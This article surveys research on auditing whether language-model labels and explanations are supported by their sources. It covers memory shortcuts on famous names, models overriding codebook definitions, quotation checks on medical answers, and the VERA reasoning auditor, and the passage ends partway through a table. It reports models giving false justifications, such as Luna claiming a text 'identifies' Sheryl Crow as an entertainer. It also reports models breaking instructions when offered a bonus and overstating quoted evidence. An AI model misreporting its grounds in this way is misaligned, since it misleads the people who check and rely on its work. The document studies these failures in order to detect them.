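Many classifiers are supposed to record only what is in a text. Suppose the motorcycle forum wants to know how often members mention the make of their machine when they ask for help. A model labels each request with a make or "not stated". Dana writes, "Mine won't start in the cold again." She owns a Triumph and has said so in dozens of older posts, which were in the model's training data. If the model answers "Triumph", it is right about her motorcycle, but the correct label is "not stated" because her request doesn't mention the make. Errors like this will make the forum's count too high, mostly because of members who post a lot.

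Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, call a label *evidentially valid* if and only if the text supports it. This means someone could give a reason for the label that is both grounded in the text and supporting, as defined earlier. Readers may still use what they know about words. If Dana had written "my Bonneville won't start", "Triumph" would be a fair label, because a Bonneville is a kind of Triumph.

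Wang and Song cross support by the text with truth about the person it names:

| | Label fits the real person | Label doesn't fit the real person |
|---|---|---|
| **Text supports the label** | Valid and true | Valid, but the text is mistaken or is about someone else with that name |
| **Text doesn't support the label** | Invalid but true: a *memory shortcut* | Invalid and false: a fabrication |

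A memory shortcut is a label that a model produces from its training when the text gives no basis for it. Ordinary test texts rarely reveal these shortcuts, because an accurate and complete text supports the same label the model learned in training.

### Famous names in ordinary lives

Wang and Song wrote *counterfactual texts* to separate the cells of the table, building each text so that they knew its valid label in advance. They started with the 1,000 people whose English Wikipedia articles had the most views in the year to October 2026 and dropped five entries that were not individuals. They looked up the occupation, age, gender and country of residence of the remaining 995 in Wikidata, a public database.

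They then put each famous name into short texts about an ordinary person. Some texts contradicted the known facts, either outright, for example by calling the person a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg, or through hints such as a birth year and a mention of leaking pipes. Others left the facts out and mentioned only that the person had, for example, joined a choir or kept a vegetable garden, so the valid label was "cannot determine". They prompted the models to use only what the text stated or clearly implied.

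Each text also appeared with up to four control names. One shared the famous person's first name, one shared the surname, one differed from the full name by a single edit, and one was an unrelated synthetic name. Only the name changed, so any difference in the labels had to come from the name.

The test covered three current commercial models: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. When given only the names, they recognised between 93 and 99 percent of the famous people, but under the standard prompt none of them gave a remembered label when the text contradicted it. Earlier research had been moving towards this result. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) recounts that in 2021 Longpre and colleagues swapped names in documents and found that models tended to answer from memory. In 2024 Xie and colleagues found that newer models readily accepted contrary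 evidence if it was coherent.

When the text left the facts out, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the remembered occupation 17.0 percentage points more often for famous names than for synthetic ones. The gap was 14.9 points for age and 6.8 for country. The other two models always answered "cannot determine" on these three questions. In one text, Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden. Luna labelled her occupation "entertainment" and gave as its reason that she "is identified as an entertainer". The text does not identify her that way, but checking the label against a biography would not reveal the false reason.

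Luna gave 359 such unsupported labels for famous people, and 354 of them (98.6 percent) were true according to Wikidata. A researcher who checked the labels against Wikidata would mark nearly all of them correct, and would probably rank Luna above the two models that followed the instructions, since "cannot determine" never matches a database entry.

Wang and Song explored their data on 300 of the famous people, then fixed their hypotheses before testing them on the other 695, where the occupation effect was 16.3 points. The effect also depended on the exact name. Names that shared only a first name or surname produced no shortcuts, and near-miss names produced them about 1 percent of the time. Wang and Song also report no effect among the people Luna had not recognised, but that comparison included only 14 people. Even if the true rate were 17 percent, a group of 14 would show no effect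 about 7 percent of the time by chance, so the control names are much better evidence.

### Isn't a famous name evidence?

Luna's answer has some merit. A newspaper reader who sees the name Sheryl Crow will assume it means the singer, and the article may not mention her job. On that view, the name is part of the text and implies the occupation. A researcher could write a codebook (the definitions of the categories and the rules for using them) that allows this inference.

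Luna's labels wouldn't suit that codebook either. It recognised 98.5 percent of the famous people but filled in an occupation for only about one in six. The rate was 30.7 points for people who had drawn steady attention all year and 7.3 for those whose page views came in a single month. A study comparing the two groups would wrongly find more biographical detail in the texts about the first group, although none of the texts contained any. People also share names, so Luna could assign an entertainment occupation to a private person called Sheryl Crow.

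We know less about how common the problem is. Two of the three models had no memory shortcuts on occupation, age or country, so the main result comes from one model, tested on short invented texts with one answer per prompt. Newer or larger models may not be safer, though. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested 27 models on questions whose answers were missing from the documents supplied. How often the models correctly declined to answer was not significantly associated with their release date or, among the 20 open-weight models, with their size. The larger open-weight models did answer more questions correctly.

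All three models, including the two cautious ones, sometimes inferred gender from the name when the text gave no other clue, and Luna did so in about a third of cases. Wang and Song leave gender out of their main measure because any name with the same first name gives the same cue, and some readers would accept that "Sheryl" clearly implies a gender. Wang and Song also asked the models to rate job applicants for leadership from notes that mentioned only hobbies. On a ten-point scale, Gemini 3.8 Flash rated applicants with famous names 0.28 points higher than those with unknown names, who averaged 1.08. Luna's increase of 0.22 points was not statistically significant in the held-out group.

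### What one sentence in the instructions can do

Wang and Song repeated the test with a sentence added to the prompt. In one version, they told the model to work fast. In another, they warned that its labels would be compared with experts' and that inaccurate annotators would lose their place. In a third, they offered a bonus for every label other than "cannot determine". The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between Luna's results for famous and synthetic names on texts that left the facts out. The last two rows give results for safeguards.

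| Prompt | Occupation | Age | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.0 | 14.9 | 6.8 |
| Work fast | 20.0 | 16.8 | 11.0 |
| Warning about accuracy | 25.7 | 23.1 | 16.6 |
| Bonus for a definite label | 29.3 | 27.4 | 14.6 |
| Reminder about namesakes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Name masked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bonus encourages the model to break the rule, so its effect is not very surprising. The warning is more worrying because a researcher might add it in good faith to get better labels. It leaves accuracy undefined, and if the experts also label from general knowledge, a remembered fact is the answer most likely to match theirs. With either sentence, about 97.5 percent of Luna's unsupported labels were still true of the famous person. The other two models stayed at or below 0.1 points throughout.

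The wording of a prompt can also keep models from answering from memory. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026), six models answered questions with no facts supplied. Their F1 was 0.035 under a prompt that restricted them to the supplied facts and 0.299 under a permissive prompt. But Wang and Song's standard prompt already contained a restriction of this kind, and Luna's shortcuts still appeared.

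The first safeguard was to tell the model that the person in the text might share a name with a public figure, and to add, "They are not that figure". The second was to replace the name with a placeholder. Both removed Luna's shortcuts and left accuracy on occupation, age and country at 99 percent or more where the text stated them.

The drawbacks were mainly in gender classification. With the reminder, Luna became too cautious, and its accuracy on texts that did indicate gender fell from 85.9 to 77.7 percent. Masking raised gender accuracy to 100 percent for all three models, because only the pronouns were left as evidence. But masking requires a program that reliably finds names, and it is useless when the task is to identify the person or study the name. In a news archive, the reminder would usually be false, because the person usually is the public figure.

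A researcher can also run every text with and without the name, and use the answer given without the name when the two answers differ. This raised Luna's average accuracy from 96.5 to 99.9 percent but required twice as many queries.

### When definitions change places

A model can also draw on outside knowledge about the label itself, applying the familiar meaning of a word such as "protest", "riot" or "toxic" instead of the definition in the prompt. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) notes that putting a moderation policy in a prompt is attractive because moderators could change the policy by editing a sentence. But if the model uses the usual meaning of "insult", editing a forum's definition will have little effect on its labels.

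Definitions differ between real codebooks. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, point out that one large project on American protests includes rallies in support of a person or issue, while another widely used scheme excludes them. They propose testing models by swapping the labels in a codebook so that each familiar label has the wrong definition.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, developed this into an audit that also records what the model does instead of following the definitions. They leave every definition as it is but attach it to a different label, and no definition may keep its own. The definition of a riot, for instance, might now stand under the label "assassination". For a report of two crowds fighting, there are four possible outcomes:

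- **Definition:** the model answers "assassination", as the altered codebook requires.
- **Original:** it answers "riot", the label that people gave the report under the real codebook.
- **Other:** it picks some other label from the list.
- **Invalid:** its answer is not on the list.

Mishra and colleagues applied ten such rearrangements to 1,000 documents from each of three collections: news reports of protests in the United States, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party manifestos. The model was Mistral-7B, a small open model.

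| Collection | Labels | Definition | Original | Other | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest reports | 8 | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% |
| Political violence | 12 | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% |
| Party manifestos | 49 | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% |

On the protest reports, picking one of the eight labels at random would match the reassigned definition 12.5 percent of the time, so a match rate of 10.75 percent does not show that the model followed the definitions. Mistral-7B also scored about as well without the definitions, with an F1 of 0.647 when given only the label names and 0.639 when given the real codebook.

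For the violence reports, by contrast, the full codebook raised F1 from 0.441 to 0.545, and only about a fifth of the answers kept the original label under the rearranged codebook. Most answers matched neither the original mapping nor the rearranged one. The definitions evidently affected the model's answers, but the model couldn't or didn't apply them as written.

Mishra and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, training them further on texts that people had labelled. Both models' F1 under the real codebook rose on all three collections. Under the rearranged codebooks, the share of original labels also rose, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. The share that followed the reassigned definitions fell for both models on the protest reports, rose by 2 points for Llama on the manifestos, and showed no reliable change in the other three cases.

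Halterman and Keith raised Mistral-7B's F1 on the violence reports from 0.53 to 0.82 by fine-tuning it. That gain is useful for reproducing the existing labels, but it doesn't show that the model would follow a revised codebook.

Examples had more influence than definitions. In one experiment, the prompt included the most similar labelled texts from the training data. When those examples kept their original labels, Mistral-7B's F1 against a fully rearranged codebook was only about 0.02. When the researchers relabelled the examples to agree with the new definitions, it rose to between 0.49 and 0.70. The model could produce labels that matched the new definitions, but it may simply have been copying them from the examples. Under the real codebook, choosing the most common label among the retrieved examples without a language model recovered 74 to 93 percent of the improvement that the examples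 brought on the manifestos and violence reports.

### Is it a fault to ignore an odd definition?

A human coder who found the definition of a riot under the heading "assassination" would probably suspect a printing error and ask about it. A coder who kept using the ordinary meanings might be acting sensibly. Mishra and colleagues present their rearrangements as a stress test, not as realistic codebooks. They report which mapping the answers match but don't claim to know why.

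The tests also don't show how people would perform. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, ran a similar test on reports of political events and report that they did not give human coders the same altered codebooks. Some of their prompts still mentioned the original labels, so the models received contradictory instructions. In Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, GPT-4 declined to answer when the definitions were plainly wrong, which may be the best response.

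Other results from He and colleagues suggest that models can use definitions when the label names don't conflict with them. When they replaced the label names with neutral codes, four small models given definitions still scored between 0.52 and 0.63, close to their usual accuracy of about 0.6. When they paired familiar names with the wrong definitions, the scores dropped to between 0.08 and 0.19.

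Realistic changes are a fairer test, and the evidence from them is mixed. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, gave nine models definitions of toxic language borrowed from other datasets. The models flagged too few comments, by 7 to 12 percentage points, when the definition was narrow and required an attack on a group, and too many, by 9 to 13 points, when it was broad. The models clearly responded to the wording, but definitions, examples and other prompt changes corrected only 34.8 percent of the errors they had made when given just the name of the task.

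Models sometimes break rules that the codebook states clearly. The manifesto codebook excludes education from its category for support of the welfare state, but Halterman and Keith report that Mistral-7B chose that category for a sentence in favour of education funding. They also added a note to some categories saying that the category did not apply to any document discussing an elephant, and they added a sentence about elephants to some documents. To pass, a model had to answer correctly with and without the note and with and without the sentence. The two small models they tested did poorly. The elephant rule is arbitrary, but it is clear and contradicts nothing else in the codebook, so a coder would have no good reason to ignore it.

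All these results come from small or older models. The largest model in Mishra and colleagues' audit was Llama-3.3-70B, which they tested on 200 documents per collection with one rearrangement. It followed the reassigned definitions for 24.5 percent of the protest and violence reports and for none of the manifesto sentences. Current commercial models may do much better, but they need to be tested separately.

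### Why human labels don't reveal either failure

Researchers usually validate a classifier by comparing its labels with people's. This reveals that a model relied on remembered facts only if the people labelled from the text alone. Coders who recognise a name may fill in the same fact the model did. A random sample will also seldom include a text that names a celebrity but leaves out the relevant detail. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) gives evidence that people do use outside knowledge. It compares models with human coders who judged political statements with and without a party's name attached. The name shifted the human labels for parties at either end of the political range, and it shifted the models' labels for centrist parties as well.

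Comparing a model's labels with human labels can't show which definition the model used, because on ordinary texts the familiar meaning, the written definition and the human label mostly agree. When He and colleagues reversed the order of the entries in a codebook without changing a word, 21.2 percent of the models' labels changed, but accuracy barely moved, from 0.619 to 0.625. In Casanova and colleagues' test, one of the borrowed definitions scored 82.6 percent, slightly better than the 82.0 percent for the data's own definitions.

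Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, make the best case for relying on agreement. They had 13 models and three doctoral students label texts from 14 political science studies with the same codebooks. Except for one older model, the models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, and models and people tended to disagree over the same texts. Clarifying a vague codebook increased agreement among people and between people and models, which suggests that capable models use what the codebook contains. This is good evidence that the models are reliable on ordinary texts, although a student and a model can also agree because both rely on the usual meaning of "protest" rather than the codebook's definition.

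Human labels may not follow the written rules. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, cite a codebook for deciding whether politicians' statements about European summits claim credit or shift blame. After several rounds of training, the original team reached an agreement of 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. Independent coders working from the published codebook reached about 0.43. The team apparently based much of its labeling on rules it never wrote down, so a model that closely matched the team's labels would have to get some of its rules from elsewhere. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) argues that a more accurate model can't remove bias caused by an incomplete codebook.

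Tai and Li propose checking which label the codebook supports when model and human labels differ. The model, the codebook or the human label may be at fault, or the case may need a new rule. The procedure is useful for repairing codebooks, but it only examines disagreements. If model and coder both write "entertainment" for a text about Sheryl Crow and her vegetable garden, nobody reviews the case. Wang and Song therefore recommend adding texts to the validation set that name well-known people but omit the relevant facts, and scoring the answers by what the text supports.

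## How is a quoted reason checked against the source?

Checking whether the text supports a label takes more work than comparing the label with a gold label, because someone has to find the supporting passage. The model can do most of the searching by quoting the words it relies on. A program can then confirm that the quotation appears in the source, and a person or a second model can judge whether it supports the label.

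### The check, step by step

1. Split the model's answer into claims. A program can cut the text into sentences, but someone has to decide which of them say anything checkable.
2. Pair each claim with its quotation. If the model puts every quotation straight after the claim it belongs to, a fixed rule is enough.
3. Search the source for the quotation by comparing strings of characters.
4. Judge whether the quotation, read on its own, supports the whole claim.

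Cutting, pairing and searching always give the same result for the same input, but deciding what counts as a claim or as support takes judgement.

The search has to allow for harmless differences. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) accepts three kinds of match. An *exact* match copies the source character for character. A *normalised* match is identical to the source after the program puts both in lower case, replaces curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones, and removes extra spaces, list bullets and reference numbers. An *elided* match contains an ellipsis, and the pieces around it appear in the source in the same order. The program ignores pieces shorter than ten characters and requires at least two others.

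Legal quotations need a further rule because lawyers put altered letters in square brackets. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), which tests how well models detect false legal citations, tells the models to leave a word such as "[W]here" out of the search but to reject the quotation if any other visible part is missing from the source.

The comment to Dana read: "Third time you've asked this, Dana. It's on page 4 of the damn manual. Anyone as thick as you should stay off this forum." Suppose a model answers "remove" because the comment insults Dana, and offers one of these quotations:

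| Quotation | Match | Supports "the comment insults Dana"? |
|---|---|---|
| "Third time you've asked this, Dana … Anyone as thick as you should stay off this forum." | elided | yes |
| "anyone as thick as you" | normalised | partly, since it doesn't show who "you" is |
| "It's on page 4 of the damn manual." | exact | no |
| "Dana, you're too thick for this forum." | none | yes, but the comment doesn't say it |

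The sentence about the manual is quoted exactly, but it contains no insult, and the forum allows swearing. A program that checked only the label and the wording of the quotation would give this answer full marks.

### Where the method comes from

The test for support goes back to *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A statement is attributable to a source if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true "according to" the source. The source doesn't have to state it directly. In one of the paper's examples, the source gives George Harrison's date of birth and the month his first solo album came out, so a reader can work out that he was 25 at the time. The statement does have to make sense by itself, so for "he was 25 years old", the reader must first use the conversation to fill in who "he" is and when he was 25.

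It is less clear how much background knowledge a reader may add to the source. Rashkin and colleagues give the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. The claim that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes follows only if the reader knows that it consists of those three films, so two careful judges could disagree about whether the source supports it.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a system that answers a question and quotes a web page as evidence. While quoting, it can produce only text that appears in the page, so every quotation is verbatim. Without that restriction, the model quoted the page exactly about 75 percent of the time after brief training. Human raters then marked an answer as supported only if the quotation alone convinced them that the whole answer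 was true.

### Fourteen models and four medical guidelines

Zhang and colleagues ran the whole procedure on answers to medical questions, using four guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes as sources. GPT-4o-mini wrote three questions for each of 74 subsections, 222 in total: one asking for a fact, one about an imaginary patient, and one about how to discuss the matter with a patient. All fourteen models received the same guideline sections for each question and had to answer in two or three short sentences, with a short verbatim quotation after each claim.

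The researchers counted each sentence that made a clinical claim as one claim, and matched each quotation only to the nearest claim before it. They then gave an LLM judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, the question, the claim and its quotations, but not the rest of the guideline. The judge classified the quotations as supporting all, some or none of the points in the claim, or as contradicting at least one. The table gives the percentage of each model's claims left after each stage. The last column adds claims for which a later search found the missing evidence.

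| Model | Has a quotation | Quotation is verbatim | At least partly supported | Fully supported | Fully supported or recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5 | 97.6 | 97.4 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 66.8 | 90.0 |
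| GPT-5.4 mini | 100.0 | 96.5 | 96.1 | 60.3 | 92.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 59.2 | 91.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.0 | 94.5 | 93.6 | 36.4 | 86.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 92.1 | 90.2 | 88.5 | 36.3 | 81.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 66.1 | 55.2 | 50.7 | 21.1 | 43.3 |
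| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

Eleven of the fourteen models attached a verbatim quotation to at least 90 percent of their claims, but they differed widely in how often the quotations supported those claims. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 both had verbatim quotations for about 98 percent of their claims. The quotations fully supported 37.1 percent of Opus 5's claims and 75.6 percent of GPT-5.4's.

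Almost all of Opus 5's losses were cases of partial support. Its quotations supported only part of each of 399 claims, gave no support for 2 and contradicted none. In one partly supported claim, Opus 5 advised telling a pregnant patient about low-dose aspirin, "started from 12 weeks' gestation", to lower her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation included the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not when to start.

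The judge classed 347 of the 401 shortfalls as additions like this one, in which Opus 5 gave a detail missing from the quotation. The other 54 were overstatements. In 40 of them Opus 5 made a recommendation stronger than the quoted one, for example by turning "may consider" into "should". In 9 it widened the group of patients, and in 5 it presented an association as a cause. The overstatements are probably more serious, because the claim is stronger or broader than the passage Opus 5 quoted to support it.

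Opus 5 also wrote longer sentences, which explains a small part of the gap, since a sentence that makes more points has more ways to fail. Among claims with a verbatim quotation, 37.8 percent of Opus 5's and 76.9 percent of GPT-5.4's were fully supported. If Opus 5 had written the same mix of short, medium and long sentences as GPT-5.4 and kept its own success rate for each length, it would have reached about 45 percent, so sentence length accounts for 7 of the 39 points.

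The instructions also affect the scores. The original prompt asked for "a SHORT verbatim passage". When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a passage supporting every point in the claim, Opus 5's score rose to 54.0 percent and GPT-5.4's to 88.2 percent. Some of Opus 5's rise may be chance, since it scored 43.4 and 43.2 percent when the researchers repeated the original test. It gained about 13 points over the average of the three original runs.

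### Was the missing evidence in the guideline?

The model may have invented an unsupported detail, or it may have read it in the guideline and not quoted it. To find out, Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Flash check the partly supported claims with additions against the sections that the answering model had read. DeepSeek had to copy out passages that supported the whole claim, and a program confirmed that the passages were verbatim. For Opus 5, DeepSeek found evidence for 316 of 345 such claims, which raised the supported share from 37.1 to 85.1 percent.

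Most of Opus 5's claims seem to have been grounded in what it had read, but a doctor who looked only at the quotations couldn't have confirmed them. The 37.1 percent therefore doesn't measure how often its claims about the guidelines were true. The recovered share is less certain than the first figure because the program checked only the wording of the new passages, and DeepSeek V4 Flash alone decided that they supported the claims.

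The original support verdicts had a better check. Two of the paper's authors independently graded 70 claims with their quotations, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge agreed with each author about as much as the two authors agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.86 and 0.81, compared with 0.85).

When the authors disagreed with the judge, they were usually more generous. Both accepted all 30 of the claims the judge had called fully supported. Of the 30 it had called partly supported, one author considered 4 fully supported and the other considered 5. This may be because the judge had been told to choose the less generous verdict when it couldn't decide. If the same proportions held for Opus 5, its true rate of full support would be 45 to 47 percent. Two other LLM judges gave somewhat different percentages, but both put Opus 5 far below GPT-5.4.

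Even the deterministic steps involve choices that affect the scores. GPT-4.1 mini tended to put all its citations at the end of an answer. Its coverage was 49.6 percent when a quotation counted only for the nearest claim and 86.3 percent when it could count for up to five. Claude Haiku 4.5 often gave a quotation in place of a claim. Once the program had removed the quotations, only 345 of Haiku's 792 sentences still counted as claims, compared with 658 of 674 for Opus 5. Of Haiku's quotations, 24 percent matched only after normalisation, so a stricter program would have rejected them.

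### Citations that point to the right topic

Other studies also find that the sources a model cites may not support its answer. In 2025 Wu and colleagues published SourceCheckup, an automated check of the web sources that models cite when they answer medical questions. According to a summary by Zhang and colleagues, an LLM judge found that half or more of the responses were not fully supported. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, notes that models that retrieve sources before answering had the same problem.

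SourceCheckup fails a whole response if even one statement is unsupported, so its result may sound worse than it is. If a response makes five statements, each with an independent 87 percent chance of being supported, it has about an even chance of passing (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.5). *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) instead splits responses into their smallest factual units. It also records whether each unit relies on a credible source, which a quotation check doesn't cover.

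*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. For the strongest models, more than 94 percent of the links worked and more than 80 percent of the linked pages were relevant, but factual accuracy was only 39 to 77 percent. Accuracy fell when the agents searched more, while link validity and relevance stayed about the same.

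*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites two more tests of such agents. In one, citation accuracy ranged from 78 to 94 percent. In the other, the best system scored 65 percent on citation quality. The tests used different questions and standards, so they don't give a general rate.

A page can be about the right subject without supporting the claim, so a prompt in *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), which deals with citations of court cases, tells the model not to accept a case merely because it concerns the right area of law. The cited page has to support the specific proposition.

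Similar wording also doesn't establish that a passage supports a claim. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) reports that models found the right document more easily than the right passage. When a program replaced the models' citations with the closest matching passages, the replacements overlapped more with the correct evidence but fitted the meaning of the claims less well.

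### From answers to labels

Zhang and colleagues studied question answering, using invented questions that the guidelines were known to answer. They consider this close to a best case. We therefore can't infer from their percentages how often a classifier's quotations support its labels, but much of their procedure also applies to classification.

Elbakian and Carton also used string matching on their five collections of labelled documents, counting how often a model failed to return even one genuine quotation. For GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the failure rate was below 5 percent in seven of the ten combinations of model and collection. The exceptions were GPT-4 Turbo on the health claims (15 percent) and both models on the full medical papers of Evidence Inference (40 percent for GPT-4 Turbo and 25 percent for Gemini). These models are old, and the length of the medical papers may have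 caused the failures there. As described earlier, GPT-4 also misread some of the passages it had quoted correctly.

In classification, judging whether a quotation supports the label takes an extra step, because the judge needs the rule as well as the text. "Anyone as thick as you should stay off this forum" justifies removal only because the forum bans insults and telling members to leave. The judge has to decide whether the quotation supports the description of the comment, and then whether a comment that fits the description breaks the rule. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the claim was usually a restatement of the guideline, so the second decision wasn't needed.

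When a quotation doesn't support the model's reason for a label, it should be easier to check whether the rest of the source does if the source is short. A judge can read a whole forum comment, so an auditor can tell with fairly little effort whether the reason is false or the model just chose a poor quotation. The two faults need different repairs, since a better prompt might fix the quotation.

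### Genuine quotations that mislead

A verbatim quotation can still reverse the meaning of its source. If a comment says "Dana, you are certainly not a complete idiot," the elided quotation "Dana, you are certainly … a complete idiot" would pass Zhang and colleagues' string check. It would probably pass their support check too, because the judge sees only the quotation. Ellipses were rare in their data, appearing in 7.3 percent of GPT-4.1 mini's quotations and no more than 2.1 percent of any other model's. But a model can also reverse the meaning without an ellipsis, by quoting "stay off this forum" from a comment that says "I'd never tell you to stay off this forum."

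Asking the model to quote whole sentences helps. A moderator who sees all of Elbakian and Carton's sentence about the barbecue restaurant can tell at once that the swear word isn't aimed at anyone. An auditor can also show the judge the sentences on either side, but then the check is slower and no longer tests whether the quotation is enough by itself.

Some sentences mislead even when quoted in full. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters judged 59.3 percent of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2 percent both true and informative. A classifier that takes a sarcastic post literally could also pass the quotation check.

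A model can also leave out the passages that count against its label. For example, a review on the motorcycle forum might read, "The zip on this jacket is excellent. Everything else fell apart within a month." A model labels the review "positive", gives the praise for the zip as its reason, and quotes the first sentence. The quotation is genuine and complete, and it fully supports the stated reason.

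To catch selective quotation, someone has to look for contrary evidence. Menick and colleagues suggest using an opposing model to search for quotations against the claim. Zhang and colleagues' recovery search could help in a similar way if it looked for passages supporting a different label. In the jacket example, it would find the second sentence.

Some indirect evidence suggests that models underplay disagreement. In *Citing Less Critically* (2026), models filled in citation sentences in scientific papers. In the human versions, 19 percent of the citations contrasted the cited work with something else, for example by disputing it. The models wrote fewer of these, and in background sections only 0.45 to 0.60 times as many as people did. The study covers how models describe other papers, not which passages they choose to quote, so it is only weak evidence about quoting.

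### Reasons that rest on absence

When a comment is labelled "keep", the reason is usually that it contains no insult, no threat and no demand that anyone leave. No quotation can show this, because it is a fact about the whole comment. The same goes for "not stated", "no evidence of X" and "none of these categories". A model can support such a reason with a quotation only if the source states the absence, as when a hospital record says "no fall reported".

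Menick and colleagues give "No US President was ever an AI researcher" as an example of a claim that is hard to support with quotations, because a model would have to list the occupation of every president. Claims about proportions are also hard to support this way. A label such as "mostly critical" depends on how much of a document is critical, which a few quotations can't show.

Requiring quotations may push a model towards the wrong answer. Menick and colleagues point out that there may be no page saying that Red Bull doesn't make wings grow, whereas a model can quote the slogan "Red Bull gives you wings" to support the false answer. A classifier that must always quote something might likewise favour "remove" over "keep".

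The alternative is to let the model return no quotation, but then there is nothing to check. In an example from Elbakian and Carton, GPT-4 judged whether a research abstract supported the claim that gene expression hardly varies between genetically identical cells. It answered that the abstract gave no information about the claim and returned an empty list of quotations, although the abstract began by saying that such cells can differ markedly. When the researchers gave GPT-4 only that sentence, it correctly answered that the claim was contradicted.

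Zhang and colleagues' percentages don't cover false claims of absence, because their filter excluded statements that a model had found nothing relevant. That was reasonable for questions with known answers, but in content moderation the same filter could exclude most of the labels, since nearly all posts are safe. Such claims were the most common flaw in the reasons that Behnam and colleagues checked.

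An auditor can check a claim that something is absent from the source by searching for a passage that contradicts it. One such passage refutes the claim, and a thorough search that finds none makes it more credible. Menick and colleagues propose much the same test, in which a negative claim stands if an opponent fails to produce evidence against it.

How much a failed search proves depends on how good the search is. Suppose a model labels 100 hospital records "no fall mentioned", and 10 of them do mention one. A search that finds 90 percent of such passages will catch 9 of the errors and leave 1 among the remaining 91 records, or about 1 percent. A search that finds only half will leave 5 among 95, or about 5 percent. In general, if a share *p* of the labels is wrong and the search finds a share *r* of the contrary passages, the share still wrong among the labels that survive is

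p(1 − r) / (1 − pr).

An auditor can estimate *r* by adding a sentence about a fall to records that have none and counting how often the search finds it. The estimate will be too high if the added sentences are plainer than real ones. For example, a nurse may have written only that the patient was "found on the floor", and a search that uses the same model as the classifier may miss this phrase for the same reason the classifier did.

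## How is a chain of reasoning checked step by step?

A quotation can support a single claim, but many reasons are chains in which each step depends on the one before. For example, a model might explain a software fault by saying that one line frees a piece of memory, a later line reads it, and nothing in between prevents the read. The chain can be wrong even if every line the model cites exists. Hu and colleagues built VERA, the Vulnerability Explanation Reasoning Auditor, to check such chains. VERA has the model enter its reasoning in a form, then compares the entries with the code and with one another.

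### The right verdict from an old comment

VERA covers faults in how C and C++ programs manage memory and similar resources. Such a program reserves a block of memory and *frees* it afterwards so that the system can reuse it. It reaches the block through a *pointer*, a variable that holds the block's address. Freeing the block doesn't erase the address, so later code can still use the pointer to access that memory, which may now hold other data. This fault is called a *use-after-free*. According to *CWE-416*, MITRE's entry for it in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, it can crash a program, leak sensitive data or let an attacker run code.

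The misleading comment mentioned earlier comes from a function that does the following:

1. Look up an entry, e, in a cache.
2. Call another function, cache_remove. A comment beside the call says that this removes e.
3. Subtract one from e's count of users, and continue only if the count is now zero.
4. Free e's name.
5. Free e.
6. Write e's name to a log.

The fault is in step 6, which reads a name that the program has already freed. The comment in step 2 is out of date, because cache_remove only removes a key from an index and frees nothing. The model relied on that comment, so it treated step 2 as freeing e and identified step 3, which reads e's count, as the use-after-free. It still gave the right verdict and named the right type of fault. The same comment misled a second model that was judging the explanation.

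### Turning the explanation into a record

Hu and colleagues define each fault by the state of a block of memory, which can be unallocated, allocated or freed. Reading a freed block is a use-after-free, freeing it again is a double free, and losing the last pointer to an allocated block is a leak. A program can apply these definitions given a list of the operations in the order they happened.

The model supplies that information in a *structured reasoning record* with four blocks. For the cache example, its entries amount to this:

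| Block | The model's entry | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One pointer, e. Step 1 allocates it, step 2 frees it and step 3 reads it. | Step 2 frees nothing, and steps 4 to 6 are missing |
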